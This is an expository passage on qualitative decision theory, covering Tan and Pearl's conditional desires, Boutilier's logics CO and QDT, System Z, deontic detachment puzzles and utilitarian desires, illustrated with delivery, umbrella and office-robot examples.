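The agent then uses the ranking to answer questions of the form "would you prefer s₁ over s₂, given f?" It first uses its default rules to infer what else is normally true when f is true, then uses the ranking to compare s₁ with s₂ in those circumstances. Suppose f is "it is cloudy", and clouds normally bring rain. The agent assumes rain and compares wearing a raincoat with not wearing one in rainy worlds. It prefers the raincoat, even though the user never stated a desire about clouds.

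Desires in this system are therefore different from Pearl's oughts. "If it is cloudy, you ought to take an umbrella" is good advice because clouds make rain likely. With all else held equal, "Desire an umbrella if it is cloudy" also covers cloudy days when it stays dry, and most people would rather not carry an umbrella on those days. A user who says it probably means they want an umbrella in the rain and expect rain when it is cloudy. In Tan and Pearl's system, the user should state the first as a desire and the second as a default rule. Lang, van der Torre and Weydert (2003), in *Hidden Uncertainty in the Logical Representation of Desires*, later studied the formal properties of desires that contain a hidden judgement about what is likely.

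An agent that consults its defaults first never has to weigh likelihood against desirability, which is an advantage. Fargier and Perny (1999) list Tan and Pearl's work with Boutilier's among the approaches that compare acts by their consequences in the most plausible states, and so need no common scale for likelihood and desirability. The disadvantage is that the agent ignores every unlikely outcome. If a fire in the chemical store has surprise rank 2, Pearl's robot goes round, but a robot that consults its defaults first assumes there will be no fire and takes the shortcut.

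Tan and Pearl also proved that their sentences can represent every possible preference among worlds if the user can rate the importance of each sentence. In the earlier delivery example, "desire part A" and "desire part B" do not determine whether delivering A alone is better than delivering B alone. Suppose the user desires A by two degrees and B by one, and each rating is the smallest difference allowed between the values of the two worlds it compares. If the agent keeps the values as close together as the sentences permit, delivering both parts gets 3, A alone gets 2, B alone gets 1 and neither gets 0.

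The theorem concerns what users can express, and does not guarantee that they can express it briefly. With twenty yes/no variables, there are so many possible rankings of the worlds that most would take over two million characters to write down in any notation. The method saves effort only when a few sentences can capture the pattern in a user's preferences.

### Exceptions, surprises and degrees

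Tan and Pearl made three changes in their second 1994 paper, *Qualitative Decision Theory*. Specific desires can override general ones, surprising worlds can count if they are extremely good or bad, and the agent can determine how strongly it prefers one option to another. The sentences now take the form "desire A by e degrees if B".

Boutilier's firm, which wants prompt delivery except to customers with overdue accounts, needs all three changes. Its wishes might be:

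1. Desire delivery by 1 degree.
2. Desire no delivery by 2 degrees if the account is overdue.
3. Desire delivery by 4 degrees if the account is overdue and the customer is important.

If general desires had no exceptions, no ranking could satisfy this list. Sentence 1 would apply to every customer, so delivery would have to be better even when the account is overdue, while sentence 2 requires the opposite. When specific desires take priority, only one sentence applies to each kind of customer.

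| Account | Customer | Sentences that apply | Sentence in force | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paid up | ordinary | 1 | 1 | deliver, by 1 |
| paid up | important | 1 | 1 | deliver, by 1 |
| overdue | ordinary | 1, 2 | 2 | withhold, by 2 |
| overdue | important | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | deliver, by 4 |

Suppose the robot knows only that a customer is disputing an invoice. Its default rules are that customers who dispute an invoice normally have overdue accounts, and that customers are normally not important. The robot therefore expects an ordinary customer with an overdue account, which is the third row. There the firm prefers withholding the parts to delivering them by 2 degrees, so the robot withholds them. If it then learns that the customer is important, the fourth row applies and it delivers.

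If the robot withholds the parts before it knows whether the customer is important, it could make a serious mistake. Pearl's arithmetic from 1993 offers one way to weigh this risk. Let the better choice in each row have a desirability of 0. Delivering to an ordinary customer with an overdue account then has −2, and withholding from an important one has −4. If it would be surprising by one unit for this customer to be important, withholding risks a loss of 4 − 1 = 3, while delivering risks a loss of 2. The robot should therefore deliver, contrary to the answer it reached from its defaults alone. If importance were surprising by three units, withholding would risk a loss of only 4 − 3 = 1, and the robot should withhold.

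This calculation also depends on where delivering and withholding fall on the scale, which the firm has not said. Sentence 3 only puts them four degrees apart. Delivering could be at +2 and withholding at −2. If importance is surprising by one unit, withholding would then risk a loss of 2 − 1 = 1. Delivering would still risk a loss of 2, and its possible gain of 2 − 1 = 1 would be too small to make up for that, so the robot should now withhold. Position matters because the ranks stand for powers of ε, which makes the stakes of a four-degree gap much larger near the end of the scale than around zero. Once surprising worlds count, the agent has to know which worlds are neutral, as well as how far apart they are.

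### Desiring coffee "if coffee or tea"

Boutilier questioned the value of Tan and Pearl's reading of conditional desires, because under it a sentence can constrain worlds where its condition is false. His example is a desire for A given "A or B", which forces worlds with neither A nor B to be worse. If A is coffee and B is tea, the desire is "if you bring me coffee or tea, I want coffee". Holding everything else equal means comparing worlds that differ only in whether there is coffee.

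| Comparison | Is "coffee or tea" true in both worlds? | What the sentence requires |
|---|---|---|
| both drinks against tea only | yes | both drinks is better |
| coffee only against neither drink | no, only in the first | coffee only is better |
| coffee only against tea only | yes | nothing, because the worlds differ in two ways |

The speaker may be about to go to bed and would rather have no drink. They only meant that if they have a drink, it should be coffee. The sentence still makes coffee better than nothing, as Boutilier complained. It also leaves out the comparison between coffee and tea, which was the point of the request. In Boutilier's own logic, the statement would mean that the best worlds with coffee or tea are worlds with coffee, and it would have no bearing on worlds with neither.

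The problem arises only when the condition mentions the thing desired. "Desire coffee if the machine is working" avoids it, because adding or removing coffee does not change whether the machine works, so both worlds in every comparison satisfy the condition. The speaker can often rephrase a problematic request so that the same is true. If one variable records whether a drink is coming and another records whether it would be coffee or tea, "desire coffee if a drink is coming" compares only worlds with a drink. This solution depends on a well-chosen description of the world, as Wellman and Doyle found that ceteris paribus goals do.

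There is also a reason to allow comparisons between worlds where the condition holds and worlds where it does not. "Desire the light on if it is off" is an ordinary wish, and the better world is one where the condition is false. Tan and Pearl's system can interpret the sentence literally. If the agent could compare only worlds where the light is off, it could never conclude that the light should be on.

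Boutilier wanted to reach that conclusion differently. He held that the light should be a goal only if the agent can switch it on, and he criticised Tan and Pearl for not modelling what an agent can do. They treat "desire the light on if it is off" and "desire sunshine if it is raining" the same way, although a robot can act only on the first.

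## Boutilier's logic of ideal preference

For Boutilier, a conditional wish describes the best situations in which its condition holds. "If the coffee machine is broken, I want tea" means that the user has tea in all the best worlds where the machine is broken. He writes such a wish as I(B|A), "ideally B given A":

I(B|A) holds if B is true in every one of the most preferred worlds where A is true.

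Without a condition, I(A) means that A is true in all the best worlds overall, which is what a goal means in classical planning. Preferences can have exceptions, as default rules do. For example, a user can prefer coffee in general, tea if the urn is empty and fresh coffee will take a while, and coffee after all if it is also late at night. These three preferences are consistent because each describes the best worlds in a different set.

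A model of Boutilier's logic CO consists of a set of worlds, a record of what is true in each, and a total preorder, which compares every pair of worlds. Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, shows why it would matter if some pairs were not compared. The "best" world can be one that is at least as good as every alternative, or one that no alternative beats. Suppose A is true in only two worlds and the ordering doesn't compare them. Neither is best in the first sense, so I(B|A) holds trivially for every B, but both are best in the second. The two senses coincide in CO because its ordering is total.

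With infinitely many worlds, there may be no best one. If a user wants a parcel after noon but as soon after noon as possible, every delivery time after noon has a better one before it. The formal definition of I(B|A) therefore requires only that there is some world w where A is true, such that B is true in every A-world at least as good as w. If A is impossible, I(B|A) holds automatically. "Ideally before 12:01, given that it comes after noon" holds because every time after noon that is at least as good as 12:00:30 is also before 12:01.

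Boutilier also defines toleration, written T(B|A), which holds if I(not-B|A) does not. This means that B is true in at least one of the best A-worlds. If the user wants tea and does not care about the cup, a blue cup and a cup of any other colour are both tolerable. By contrast, I(B|A) and I(not-B|A) can both hold only if A is impossible.

As a guide to action, I(B|A) can be read roughly as "if A, do B". This reading suits an agent that knows only A and cannot change it. If such an agent fails to ensure B, it ends up in a worse A-world than it had to. But if the robot can repair the coffee machine, that may be better than bringing tea. And if the user also wants milk in the tea, bringing tea alone may not be enough to reach the best of the remaining worlds.

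### The umbrella theory

Suppose a user tells a robot "umbrella if it rains", I(U|R), and "ideally no umbrella", I(not-U). The two statements are consistent, and together they imply I(not-R), meaning that ideally it does not rain. If it rained in one of the best worlds, that world would also be among the best rainy worlds, so the first statement would require an umbrella there, contradicting the second. The robot can therefore infer that its user prefers dry weather, although the user only stated preferences about umbrellas.

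The user now adds "no umbrella if it rains and I drive to work", I(not-U|R and D). By the same argument, this implies I(not-D|R), so ideally the user walks to work when it rains. Boutilier asks whether the user meant that. Many people who accept all three statements would still rather drive in the rain. Here is one possible ranking of the four rainy worlds for each kind of user.

| Rainy worlds | User who would rather walk | User who would rather drive |
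|---|---|---|
| Best | walk, umbrella | drive, no umbrella |
| Second | drive, no umbrella | walk, umbrella |
| Third | drive, umbrella | drive, umbrella |
| Worst | walk, no umbrella | walk, no umbrella |

In the right-hand column, "umbrella if it rains" is false as an ideal preference, because the best rainy world has no umbrella. The accurate statement would be "umbrella if it rains and I walk".

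Both inferences follow from a general law of CO. If C is ideal given A, but not given both A and B, then not-B is ideal given A. So whenever a user states an exception, the agent can infer that the user would rather it did not arise. This is reasonable for rain and overdue accounts, but not when the exception is good luck. Someone might say "I want to take the bus, but not if a colleague offers me a lift." If we read both halves as ideal preferences, they imply that ideally no colleague offers a lift.

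Boutilier explains that people often leave out part of the condition. A user who would rather drive to work, but usually can't, can say "I want my umbrella if it's raining" without seeming to contradict themselves, because they have in mind a typical rainy day, when they walk. He calls this an expected preference, because its condition implicitly includes whatever is normally true when the stated condition holds. He also distinguishes strict preferences, which a person wants satisfied whatever else they must give up. C is strictly preferred if every world where C is true is better than every world where it is false.

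An agent that recognises an expected preference can learn from it what normally happens. Suppose the robot knows that its user ideally drives when it rains and does not want an umbrella when driving. The user then states an expected preference for an umbrella in the rain. The robot does not control how the user travels. If it expected the user to drive on rainy days, or had no expectation either way, the best worlds it could consider would be ones where the user drives without an umbrella. The request makes sense only if the user normally walks when it rains, so the robot can add that as a default rule. It can draw this conclusion only if it knows that the user means an expected preference, because the same words can also express an ideal one.

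### Why a wish and a fact do not yield a goal

CO does not include the law philosophers call factual detachment, which infers I(B) from I(B|A) and A. This law would let a robot conclude that a user wants an umbrella from the facts that the user wants one when it rains and that it is raining. Adding it to CO would rule out exceptions. On a rainy day, the robot would infer I(U). If it then learned that the user was driving, it would also infer I(not-U) from the statement about driving in the rain. I(U) would still follow from the rain and the first statement, so the robot would have a contradiction. Parent notes that an exception also requires a second law to fail, the one that would allow "umbrella if it rains" to imply "umbrella if it rains and I drive".

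A similar step is valid in CO. If B is ideal given A, and A is ideal, then B is ideal. Both steps were already familiar from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, where the valid one is called deontic detachment. In 1969 Bengt Hansson proposed that "B ought to be the case, given A" means that B is true in all the best A-worlds. David Lewis illustrates the idea in *Semantic analyses for dyadic deontic logic*. Ideally nobody robs you, so nobody has to help you after a robbery. But given that somebody has robbed you, you ought to receive help, because you receive it in the best worlds where you have been robbed.

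Boutilier's *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals* proves that the purely conditional part of CO has exactly the same theorems as Hansson's system and is equivalent to one of Lewis's logics. Hansson had defined his system by its models, without axioms. Spohn's *An Analysis of Hansson's Dyadic Deontic Logic* (1975) gives a complete set of axioms and shows that a mechanical procedure can decide whether any formula is a theorem.

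The two kinds of detachment conflict in a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, give this version:

1. Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother.
2. If she buys the ticket, she ought to call to say she is coming.
3. If she does not buy the ticket, she ought not to call.
4. She does not buy the ticket.

The first two sentences imply, by deontic detachment, that she ought to call, while the last two imply, by factual detachment, that she ought not to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic*, researchers tended to split over which kind of detachment to accept, since nobody could accept both without restriction. Willer's *Dynamic Thoughts on Ifs and Oughts* places Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer among those who keep deontic detachment and reject factual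 detachment.

Loewer and Belzer complained that Lewis's logic could not express actual obligations or derive them from conditional ones. In that logic, the first sentence means that Arabella buys a ticket in the ideal worlds. But the real world may be far from ideal, and Arabella needs to know whether to call. They also objected to a system by Azizah al-Hibri that accepts factual detachment. It correctly implies that Arabella ought not to call, but it also implies that she never had an obligation to call, even while she could still buy the ticket.

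Boutilier leaves factual detachment out of the logic. Instead, the agent collects everything it knows into a knowledge base, KB, and finds the best worlds that fit all of it. Its actual preferences are the propositions B for which I(B|KB) holds. Given the first three sentences of Arabella's case, the best worlds overall are those where she buys a ticket and calls, and "no ticket, no call" is better than "no ticket, but a call". Once KB includes the fact that she has not bought a ticket, she should not call. This doesn't contradict the statement that ideally she calls, which remains true because it is about the best worlds overall.

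The robot can handle the umbrella in the same way. If it knows only that it is raining, the best worlds that fit its knowledge include an umbrella. When it learns that the user is driving, it considers a smaller set of worlds and withdraws its earlier conclusion. But logic alone doesn't let the robot keep a conclusion when it learns an irrelevant fact. If it learns that today is Tuesday, the user's statements don't rule out a different preference for rainy Tuesdays, so the robot has to assume that the day makes no difference.

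Loewer and Belzer had proposed a similar solution. They rank complete histories, and at every moment the actual obligation is to bring about one of the best histories still attainable. As long as Arabella can still buy the ticket, she ought to buy it and call. Once she can no longer buy it, she ought not to call. Their rule treats as fixed only what nobody can change any more, while Boutilier's first version treats every known fact as fixed. If Arabella has no ticket but could still buy one, that version implies that she should not call. He later corrected this by separating the facts an agent can change from those it cannot.

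Loewer and Belzer were also more cautious about unknown facts. Since nobody knows everything that can no longer change, they allow detachment only when the known fact is "ethically sufficient", meaning that no further facts would alter the verdict. They cite a court case about whether a man who had murdered his grandfather could inherit under the grandfather's will. The valid will was a reason to let him inherit, but not a sufficient one, and the court refused. An agent that used Boutilier's rule and knew only about the will would conclude that the man should inherit. It would withdraw that conclusion on learning of the murder, but it might already have paid him by then.

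### All else being normal

The umbrella example also shows how an ideal preference differs from a ceteris paribus one. Suppose the user says "umbrella if it rains", and the only other variable is whether the user walks or drives.

| | All else being equal (strict) | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | With rain, an umbrella is better than none both when walking and when driving | The best rainy worlds include an umbrella |
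| Can the user prefer no umbrella when driving? | No | Yes |
| Benefit of bringing the umbrella in the rain | The user is better off however they travel | The user is better off if they travel as in the best rainy worlds |
| Adding the exception for driving | Restate the wish as "if it rains and I walk" | Keep the wish and add a second statement |

If every combination of values is possible, the strict ceteris paribus statement implies the ideal one. If one of the best rainy worlds had no umbrella, adding an umbrella would give a better rainy world, which is impossible. The ideal statement does not imply the strict one, because a user who prefers walking to driving when it rains may want an umbrella when walking but not when driving.

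Boutilier calls ceteris paribus goals absolute and thinks very few real goals qualify. Even "Thou shalt not kill" typically has an exception for self-defence. A user could write every exception into the condition, but the result would be long and unnatural, and they might forget one. Once a goal is absolute, though, a robot can act on it without checking anything outside the condition. If the user wants an umbrella in the rain however they travel, the robot does not need to know whether they are driving.

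Boutilier's loose translation of Wellman and Doyle's goals into CO makes them look even rarer than they are. He renders "P is a goal" as I(P|α) for every proposition α that is consistent with P. If P is having an umbrella, α could be true in just two worlds, one with an umbrella and one without, chosen from anywhere in the ordering, so the translation requires every world with an umbrella to be better than every world without one. This condition is Boutilier's own strict preference, and it is much stronger than Wellman and Doyle's. To match theirs, α would have to be restricted to complete descriptions of everything except P.

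Boutilier summarises his alternative by saying that if B is a goal given A, doing B will improve matters "all else being normal". Strictly, I(B|A) concerns the best A-worlds, which may not be normal. For example, the user who would rather walk in the rain usually has to drive because the office is too far away. This user still has the ideal preference "umbrella if it rains". A robot that knows only that it is raining will bring the umbrella, and the user will probably end up driving with it. That is the third-best rainy world in the ranking above, and leaving the umbrella at home would have led to the second-best. To act well when things are normal, the robot has to add its expectations, which come from the normality ordering, to its facts before it looks for the best worlds. If it expects the user to drive, the best remaining worlds have no umbrella.

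An ideal preference can also give less guidance than a ceteris paribus one when the best worlds cannot be achieved. Suppose the user ideally wants part A delivered and ideally wants part B delivered. If the robot cannot find B, these two preferences do not imply that delivering A alone is better than delivering nothing, whereas two strict ceteris paribus goals would.

It is sometimes better to leave open whether a user who wants two things together also wants one without the other. In CO, whatever an ideal preference implies is also ideal, so if a user ideally has both shoes from the shop, they ideally have the left one. This describes only the best worlds, where the right shoe is there too. If the shop has only the left shoe, the statement gives the robot no reason to bring it home. A user who wants part A even without part B has to add a separate preference, I(A|not-B). With more parts,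 more combinations can be missing, and the agent has to make assumptions about any that the user doesn't cover.

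## What to assume about preferences nobody stated

Preference statements, like default rules, usually fit many orderings, so an agent must either accept only the conclusions that hold in all of them or pick one ordering and act on it. Boutilier's definitions work either way, but his example of a workshop robot suggests that an agent that accepts only the shared conclusions will often be unable to decide anything.

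### The painted part

The robot has one instruction, I(P|B), which means that a blemished part should ideally be painted. It knows that a part is blemished, so it concludes that it should paint the part. Then it learns that the part is going to a particular warehouse, and the conclusion no longer follows. As with the umbrella on rainy Tuesdays, the logic allows an exception that the user has not mentioned, such as leaving parts for this warehouse unpainted.

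The user could settle the matter by saying that they don't mind blemished parts going to the warehouse. If S means that the part is going there, this statement is T(S|B), and in CO it and I(P|B) together imply I(P|B and S). But the robot may also learn what day it is or who ordered the part, and the user would have to declare those facts and their combinations harmless too.

The robot also has trouble choosing how to paint the part. Suppose it must first move a piece of equipment to location D, E or F, and the user has not mentioned any of them. In some orderings that fit the instruction, the best worlds have the equipment at D, and in others at E or F. The robot can infer that at least one location is acceptable, but not which one, so it cannot decide what to do.

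Boutilier solves this by applying System Z to preferences, which makes every world as good as the statements allow. The example has 24 worlds, since the part may or may not be blemished, painted and bound for the warehouse, and the equipment has three possible locations. The six worlds in which the part is blemished and unpainted drop to a second level, and the other 18 share the top level. Once the robot knows that the part is blemished, the best worlds left are the six in which it is painted, and they include both destinations and all three locations. The robot can therefore paint the part and put the equipment wherever is convenient.

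Boutilier assumes that in any given situation, the agent cares only about what it can derive from the user's statements. He calls this "only preferring" and modelled it on "only knowing" in logics of belief, where an agent believes nothing beyond what follows from its stated beliefs. Users are indifferent to most things, and he wanted to spare them from having to say so. He compares this burden to the frame problem in AI, the difficulty of describing what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged.

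### Preference or indifference as the starting point

Tan and Pearl instead assume indifference by default, so a world is neither good nor bad unless the user's statements make it so. Boutilier thought this was the wrong assumption for an agent that has to derive goals.

His argument concerns Pref(C), the set of best worlds in a context C. The agent behaves correctly if it brings about any world in this set. The statement I(A|C) excludes worlds where A is false, and System Z excludes no other C-worlds. If some other assumption also excluded the worlds with the equipment at D, the robot would have to paint the part and also keep the equipment away from D, which nobody asked for.

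Boutilier's statements would run into this problem if the agent were assumed to be as indifferent between worlds as the statements allow. I(P|B) requires only that some painted world be better than all six unpainted ones. The smallest departure from indifference is to raise a single painted world, perhaps one with the equipment at E, and the robot would then have to aim for exactly that world. But Tan and Pearl's statements compare worlds with all else held equal, so every painted world must be better than the unpainted world with the same destination and equipment location. If the agent keeps the worlds as close together as this permits, all six painted worlds are equally good, and Pref(B) is the same as under System Z. In this example, then, the argument counts against combining Tan and Pearl's assumption with Boutilier's statements, but not against Tan and Pearl's own system.

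Boutilier also said he could make no sense of a drift towards indifference in his framework, because his scale has no neutral point between good and bad. He added that classical decision theory has none either, since it judges outcomes only relative to one another. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) makes a similar point about utilitarians who want to maximise desire satisfaction. They need a zero point to say whether adding a person to the population is good or bad, and they can't get one from preferences. Adding the same amount to all of a person's utilities leaves their preferences unchanged but can turn a negative utility into a positive one.

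An agent can start from indifference without a scale that runs from bad through neutral to good, even though an ordering alone does not determine a neutral point. Dubois, Lorini and Prade (2014), in *Nonmonotonic Desires*, use a scale whose lowest level, 0, means indifference, not repulsion. They assume that an agent never desires a situation more than it has explicitly claimed to, so they rank every world as low as the statements allow. They also judge a proposition by the worst world in which it is true. "Desire paint if the part is blemished" then means that, among worlds with a blemished part, the worst painted world is better than the worst unpainted one.

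| Part | System Z | Lowest level the desire allows |
|---|---|---|
| not blemished | best | indifferent |
| blemished and painted | best | desired |
| blemished and unpainted | worse | indifferent |

Under both assumptions, the robot paints a blemished part and can choose where to do so. A plan that also scratches the floor is just as good, because nobody stated a preference about the floor. The assumptions differ in the first row. Under System Z, an undamaged part is as good as a repaired one. In the right-hand column it is worse, so a robot that used this ranking to choose between them would have a reason to blemish a good part and then paint it. Dubois and colleagues prevent this by separating the condition from the desire, so that the agent first checks whether the part is blemished and applies the desire for paint only if it is. System Z doesn't need this check here, which seems a better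 reason for choosing it than the ones Boutilier gave.

### Losing one of two wishes

System Z does worse when a user has two separate wishes and the robot can satisfy only one. Suppose the user ideally wants part A delivered and, separately, ideally wants part B delivered. The world with both parts must rank first. If we allow ties, there are 13 ways to rank the other three worlds. Delivering only A is better than delivering neither part in five of these rankings, worse in five and equal in three.

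System Z selects the ranking in which all three worlds tie. As in the drowning problem, the cause is that a second violation in the same layer does not lower a world any further. If the robot cannot find B, it is therefore indifferent to whether it delivers A. The statements alone left that question open, and System Z resolves it in the least helpful way, with the same result as the classical planning goal.

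Zhou and Chen give an everyday example in *Partial Implication Semantics for Desirable Propositions*. Alice wants milk and bread. She knows that the shop has bread but not whether it has milk. A classical planner would keep her at home because no plan is sure to achieve the whole goal. Zhou and Chen call a proposition desirable if it is both useful and harmless to the goal, however it comes true. Bread passes this test. "Bread but no milk" fails because it rules out part of the goal, and "milk or tea" fails because it could come true through tea alone. The test gives the right answer for Alice, but it would also count buying a left shoe as desirable for someone who wants a pair, because it treats part of a goal as worth having without the rest.

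Starting from indifference produces the opposite tie. If every world is as low as Dubois and colleagues' reading of the two wishes allows, the world with neither part is at the bottom and the other three tie for the top. A robot with this ranking still delivers A if it has lost B, but it has no reason to fetch B once it has delivered A.

Boutilier suggests borrowing a repair from default reasoning and counting the violated wishes. In the table, 0 is best and higher numbers are worse.

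| World | System Z | Lowest level the wishes allow | Violated wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Counting removes both unwanted ties. The robot delivers A when it cannot find B, and it keeps looking for B after it has delivered A.

Counting violations, however, gives every wish equal weight. Suppose a user wants a part to arrive unbroken, on the top shelf and with its label facing out. If the robot must either break the part or get both the shelf and the label wrong, breaking the part ranks higher because it violates one wish rather than two.

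Counting also makes the result depend on how the user divides up their wishes. In CO, I(A) and I(B) are together equivalent to I(A and B), and System Z ranks the worlds identically in both cases. Counting gives 0, 1, 1, 2 for the two separate wishes but 0, 1, 1, 1 for the single one. This can be useful, because someone who wants a pair of shoes can ask for both in one wish and avoid being brought only one. But a user who states the same wish twice in different words accidentally doubles its weight.

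Simple counting also mishandles exceptions. For Boutilier's firm, delivering to a customer with an overdue account violates the exception, and withholding violates the general wish for delivery, so the two options tie. The agent can avoid the tie by keeping System Z's layers and counting only within each layer. It then withholds the delivery, because the exception is in a higher layer and violating it is worse.

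Even then, the layers rank wishes by how specific they are, and a specific wish can be trivial. If the user adds that the label should face in when the shelf has a glass door, that wish goes into the higher layer because it overrides the general one about labels, while the wish for an unbroken part stays in the lower layer. With a glass door, the robot would rather break the part than face its label out.

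### Wishes as gains and losses of utility

The missing information is how much each wish matters. Lang, van der Torre and Weydert supply it with what they call utilitarian desires. Violating a desire brings a loss of utility, like a penalty, and fulfilling it brings a gain, like a reward. The agent adds up the gains and losses in each world to obtain a utility function, and then uses that function to rank the worlds. In the simplest case:

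U(w) = gains from the desires fulfilled in w − losses from the desires violated in w

Counting violated wishes is the special case in which every loss is 1 and every gain is 0. If the user cares more about part A, the loss could be 2 for missing A and 1 for missing B. The four worlds then have utilities of 0 for both parts, −1 for A only, −2 for B only and −3 for neither, so a robot that can carry only one part brings A. If the loss is 10 for breaking a part and 1 for misplacing a label, the robot also stops breaking parts to get labels right. But the user now has to say how large each loss is, since ranking the wishes by importance doesn't determine whether one serious violation outweighs several small ones.

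When the wishes are unconditional, the agent ranks the worlds the same way whether it counts gains or losses. Two rewards of 1 give utilities of 2, 1, 1 and 0, which put the worlds in the same order as two penalties of 1. With a conditional wish, the choice matters because worlds where the condition is false bring neither a gain nor a loss. A reward for painting blemished parts makes a repaired part better than an undamaged one, which again gives the robot a reason to cause damage. A penalty for leaving blemished parts unpainted makes the two equally good, as System Z does.

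Penalties can create a bad incentive. Suppose the wish is "if a customer complains, apologise". A robot that loses utility whenever a complaint goes unanswered, but has no way to apologise, does better if it stops customers from complaining. System Z has the same flaw, since it also ranks a world with no complaint above one with a complaint and no apology. Both treat the wish as a reason to prefer that customers not complain, which the user may never have intended.

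In *Parameters for Utilitarian Desires in a Qualitative Decision Theory*, van der Torre and Weydert (2001) describe desires with three parameters that the modeller can adjust. Polarity is the relation between gains and losses, and strength is the desire's importance. Lifting determines how the agent works out the utility of a proposition from the utilities of the worlds where it is true. For example, the agent could judge "the part is painted" by the best world where it is true, as in Boutilier's ideal preferences, or by the worst, as Dubois and colleagues do. Van der Torre and Weydert made the parameters adjustable because, in their view, researchers agreed on the logical properties of default rules but not on those of desires.

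## Deriving goals from default beliefs and abilities

Even a complete ranking of worlds does not determine what an agent should do, because that also depends on what the agent expects and what it can change. Boutilier's *Toward a Logic for Qualitative Decision Theory* combines these in a logic called QDT, which derives goals from rough versions of the utilities, probabilities and actions used in classical decision theory.

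QDT combines Boutilier's two orderings of worlds. The preference ordering determines the ideal preferences, and the normality ordering determines the default rules (written A ⇒ B).

### From known facts to ideal goals

An agent that uses QDT derives its goals in four steps:

1. It collects the facts it knows in a knowledge base, KB.
2. It finds the most normal worlds where KB is true. Everything true in all of them belongs to the default closure, Cl(KB).
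3. It finds the best worlds where Cl(KB) is true.
4. Any proposition that is true in all of those worlds is an ideal goal. In symbols, α is an ideal goal if I(α|Cl(KB)).

Boutilier illustrates this with a new version of the umbrella example, in which it can't rain without clouds. The user most prefers dry weather without an umbrella, then rain with one, then dry weather with one, and finally rain without one. The robot knows that it is cloudy and that clouds normally bring rain. If it skipped step 2, it would look for the best cloudy worlds, find that they are dry, and leave the umbrella at home. With step 2, it expects rain, and the best rainy world includes an umbrella, so its goal is to bring one. If it then learns that it won't rain, rain drops out of the default closure and the goal changes to leaving the umbrella behind.

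Anything that follows from an ideal goal is also an ideal goal, so there are infinitely many, including useless ones such as "I have an umbrella or the shop is shut". To avoid working through them all, Boutilier looks for a sufficient condition, which is a proposition that guarantees one of the best worlds given what the agent takes as fixed. Having an umbrella is sufficient here, so the robot achieves all its ideal goals by taking one.

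### What the agent can change

Some ideal goals make no sense as instructions. "Ideally A, given A" is a law of the logic, so a robot that expects rain has rain as an ideal goal. If it knew it was cloudy but had no expectation about rain, its ideal goals would include "no rain", which it can't bring about. Boutilier had earlier suggested thinking of ideal goals as the wishes of an agent that cannot change its situation.

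To separate wishes from goals, he divides the yes/no variables into those the agent controls and those it does not. For each variable that it controls, the agent has one action that makes the variable true and another that makes it false, and neither action affects any other variable. This gives three kinds of proposition:

- A proposition is controllable if the agent can make it true and can also make it false, whatever values the uncontrolled variables have.
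- It is influenceable if the agent can do both for at least one combination of those values.
- It is uninfluenceable if there is no such combination.

| Proposition | If it rains | If it stays dry | Controllable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| there is tea | the robot decides | the robot decides | yes |
| there is tea or it rains | true whatever the robot does | the robot decides | no, only influenceable |
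| it rains | true whatever the robot does | false whatever the robot does | no, uninfluenceable |
| the user has an umbrella exactly when it rains | the robot decides | the robot decides | yes |

The last row shows a gap in the definition. The robot can make "an umbrella exactly when it rains" true in any weather, but only if it knows what the weather will be. Boutilier also gives a quicker test, which he presents as equivalent. It requires, among other things, that some choice of values for the controlled variables guarantees the proposition by itself. The umbrella proposition meets the definition but fails this test, so the two are not equivalent. The difference disappears if the agent knows the value of every variable it does not control, and Boutilier's corrected definition of a goal assumes that it does.

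Discarding the ideal goals that the agent can't control would not be enough. Suppose the thermostat is low and the user would like it high. Because the robot knows that the setting is low, "the thermostat is low" is an ideal goal. The robot can also control the setting, so it would keep this goal and leave the thermostat alone.

Boutilier's solution is to change what the agent holds fixed. The agent still works out the default closure from everything it knows, but then keeps only the uninfluenceable part, which he calls UI(KB). A proposition α is a complete-knowledge goal, or CK-goal, if

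I(α|UI(KB)) and α is controllable.

Under this definition, a robot in a dark room has the goal "the light is on" if it controls the light, and Arabella should buy her ticket and call while she still can.

### The office robot

Boutilier's main example is a robot that prepares an office before its user arrives. It can bring coffee, bring tea and set the thermostat high or low. The user wants tea and a high setting if it rains, and coffee and a low setting otherwise. The drink matters more than the temperature, and the user doesn't mind getting both drinks.

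| Rank | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Best | tea, high | coffee, low |
| Second | tea, low | coffee, high |
| Third | no tea, high | no coffee, low |
| Worst | no tea, low | no coffee, high |

The robot knows that it is overcast, that the thermostat is low and that there is no coffee or tea. Its only default rule is that overcast skies normally bring rain.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
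| Known facts | overcast, thermostat low, no coffee, no tea |
| Default closure | the same facts, plus rain |
| Uninfluenceable part | overcast, rain |
| Best worlds that fit it | tea and a high thermostat, with or without coffee |
| Sets of actions | bring tea and turn up the thermostat, or do both and also bring coffee |

If the robot had held the whole default closure fixed, the only world consistent with it would have been the one where the robot does nothing. Under the corrected definition, the robot has two suitable sets of actions. Boutilier suggests that it would normally choose the smaller one to save effort. A user who wants exactly one drink can also say so, which rules out bringing both.

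Although the robot ignores the current thermostat setting when it looks for the best worlds, it may need the setting to predict the weather. Suppose overcast skies alone do not make rain likely, but the user usually turns up the thermostat the night before if they expect rain. An overcast morning with a high thermostat setting is then a sign of rain, so the robot has to use the setting in step 2 before ignoring it.

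Boutilier's earlier version of the example depends entirely on this kind of evidence. The user normally wants a low setting. If the thermostat is high, the user probably set it high and wants it that way. But if the user stayed at home that morning, the caretaker probably turned it up, and the user still wants it low. A robot that finds the thermostat high should therefore leave it alone unless the robot knows that the user stayed at home, in which case it should turn the thermostat down.

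### One-way actions and more than one agent

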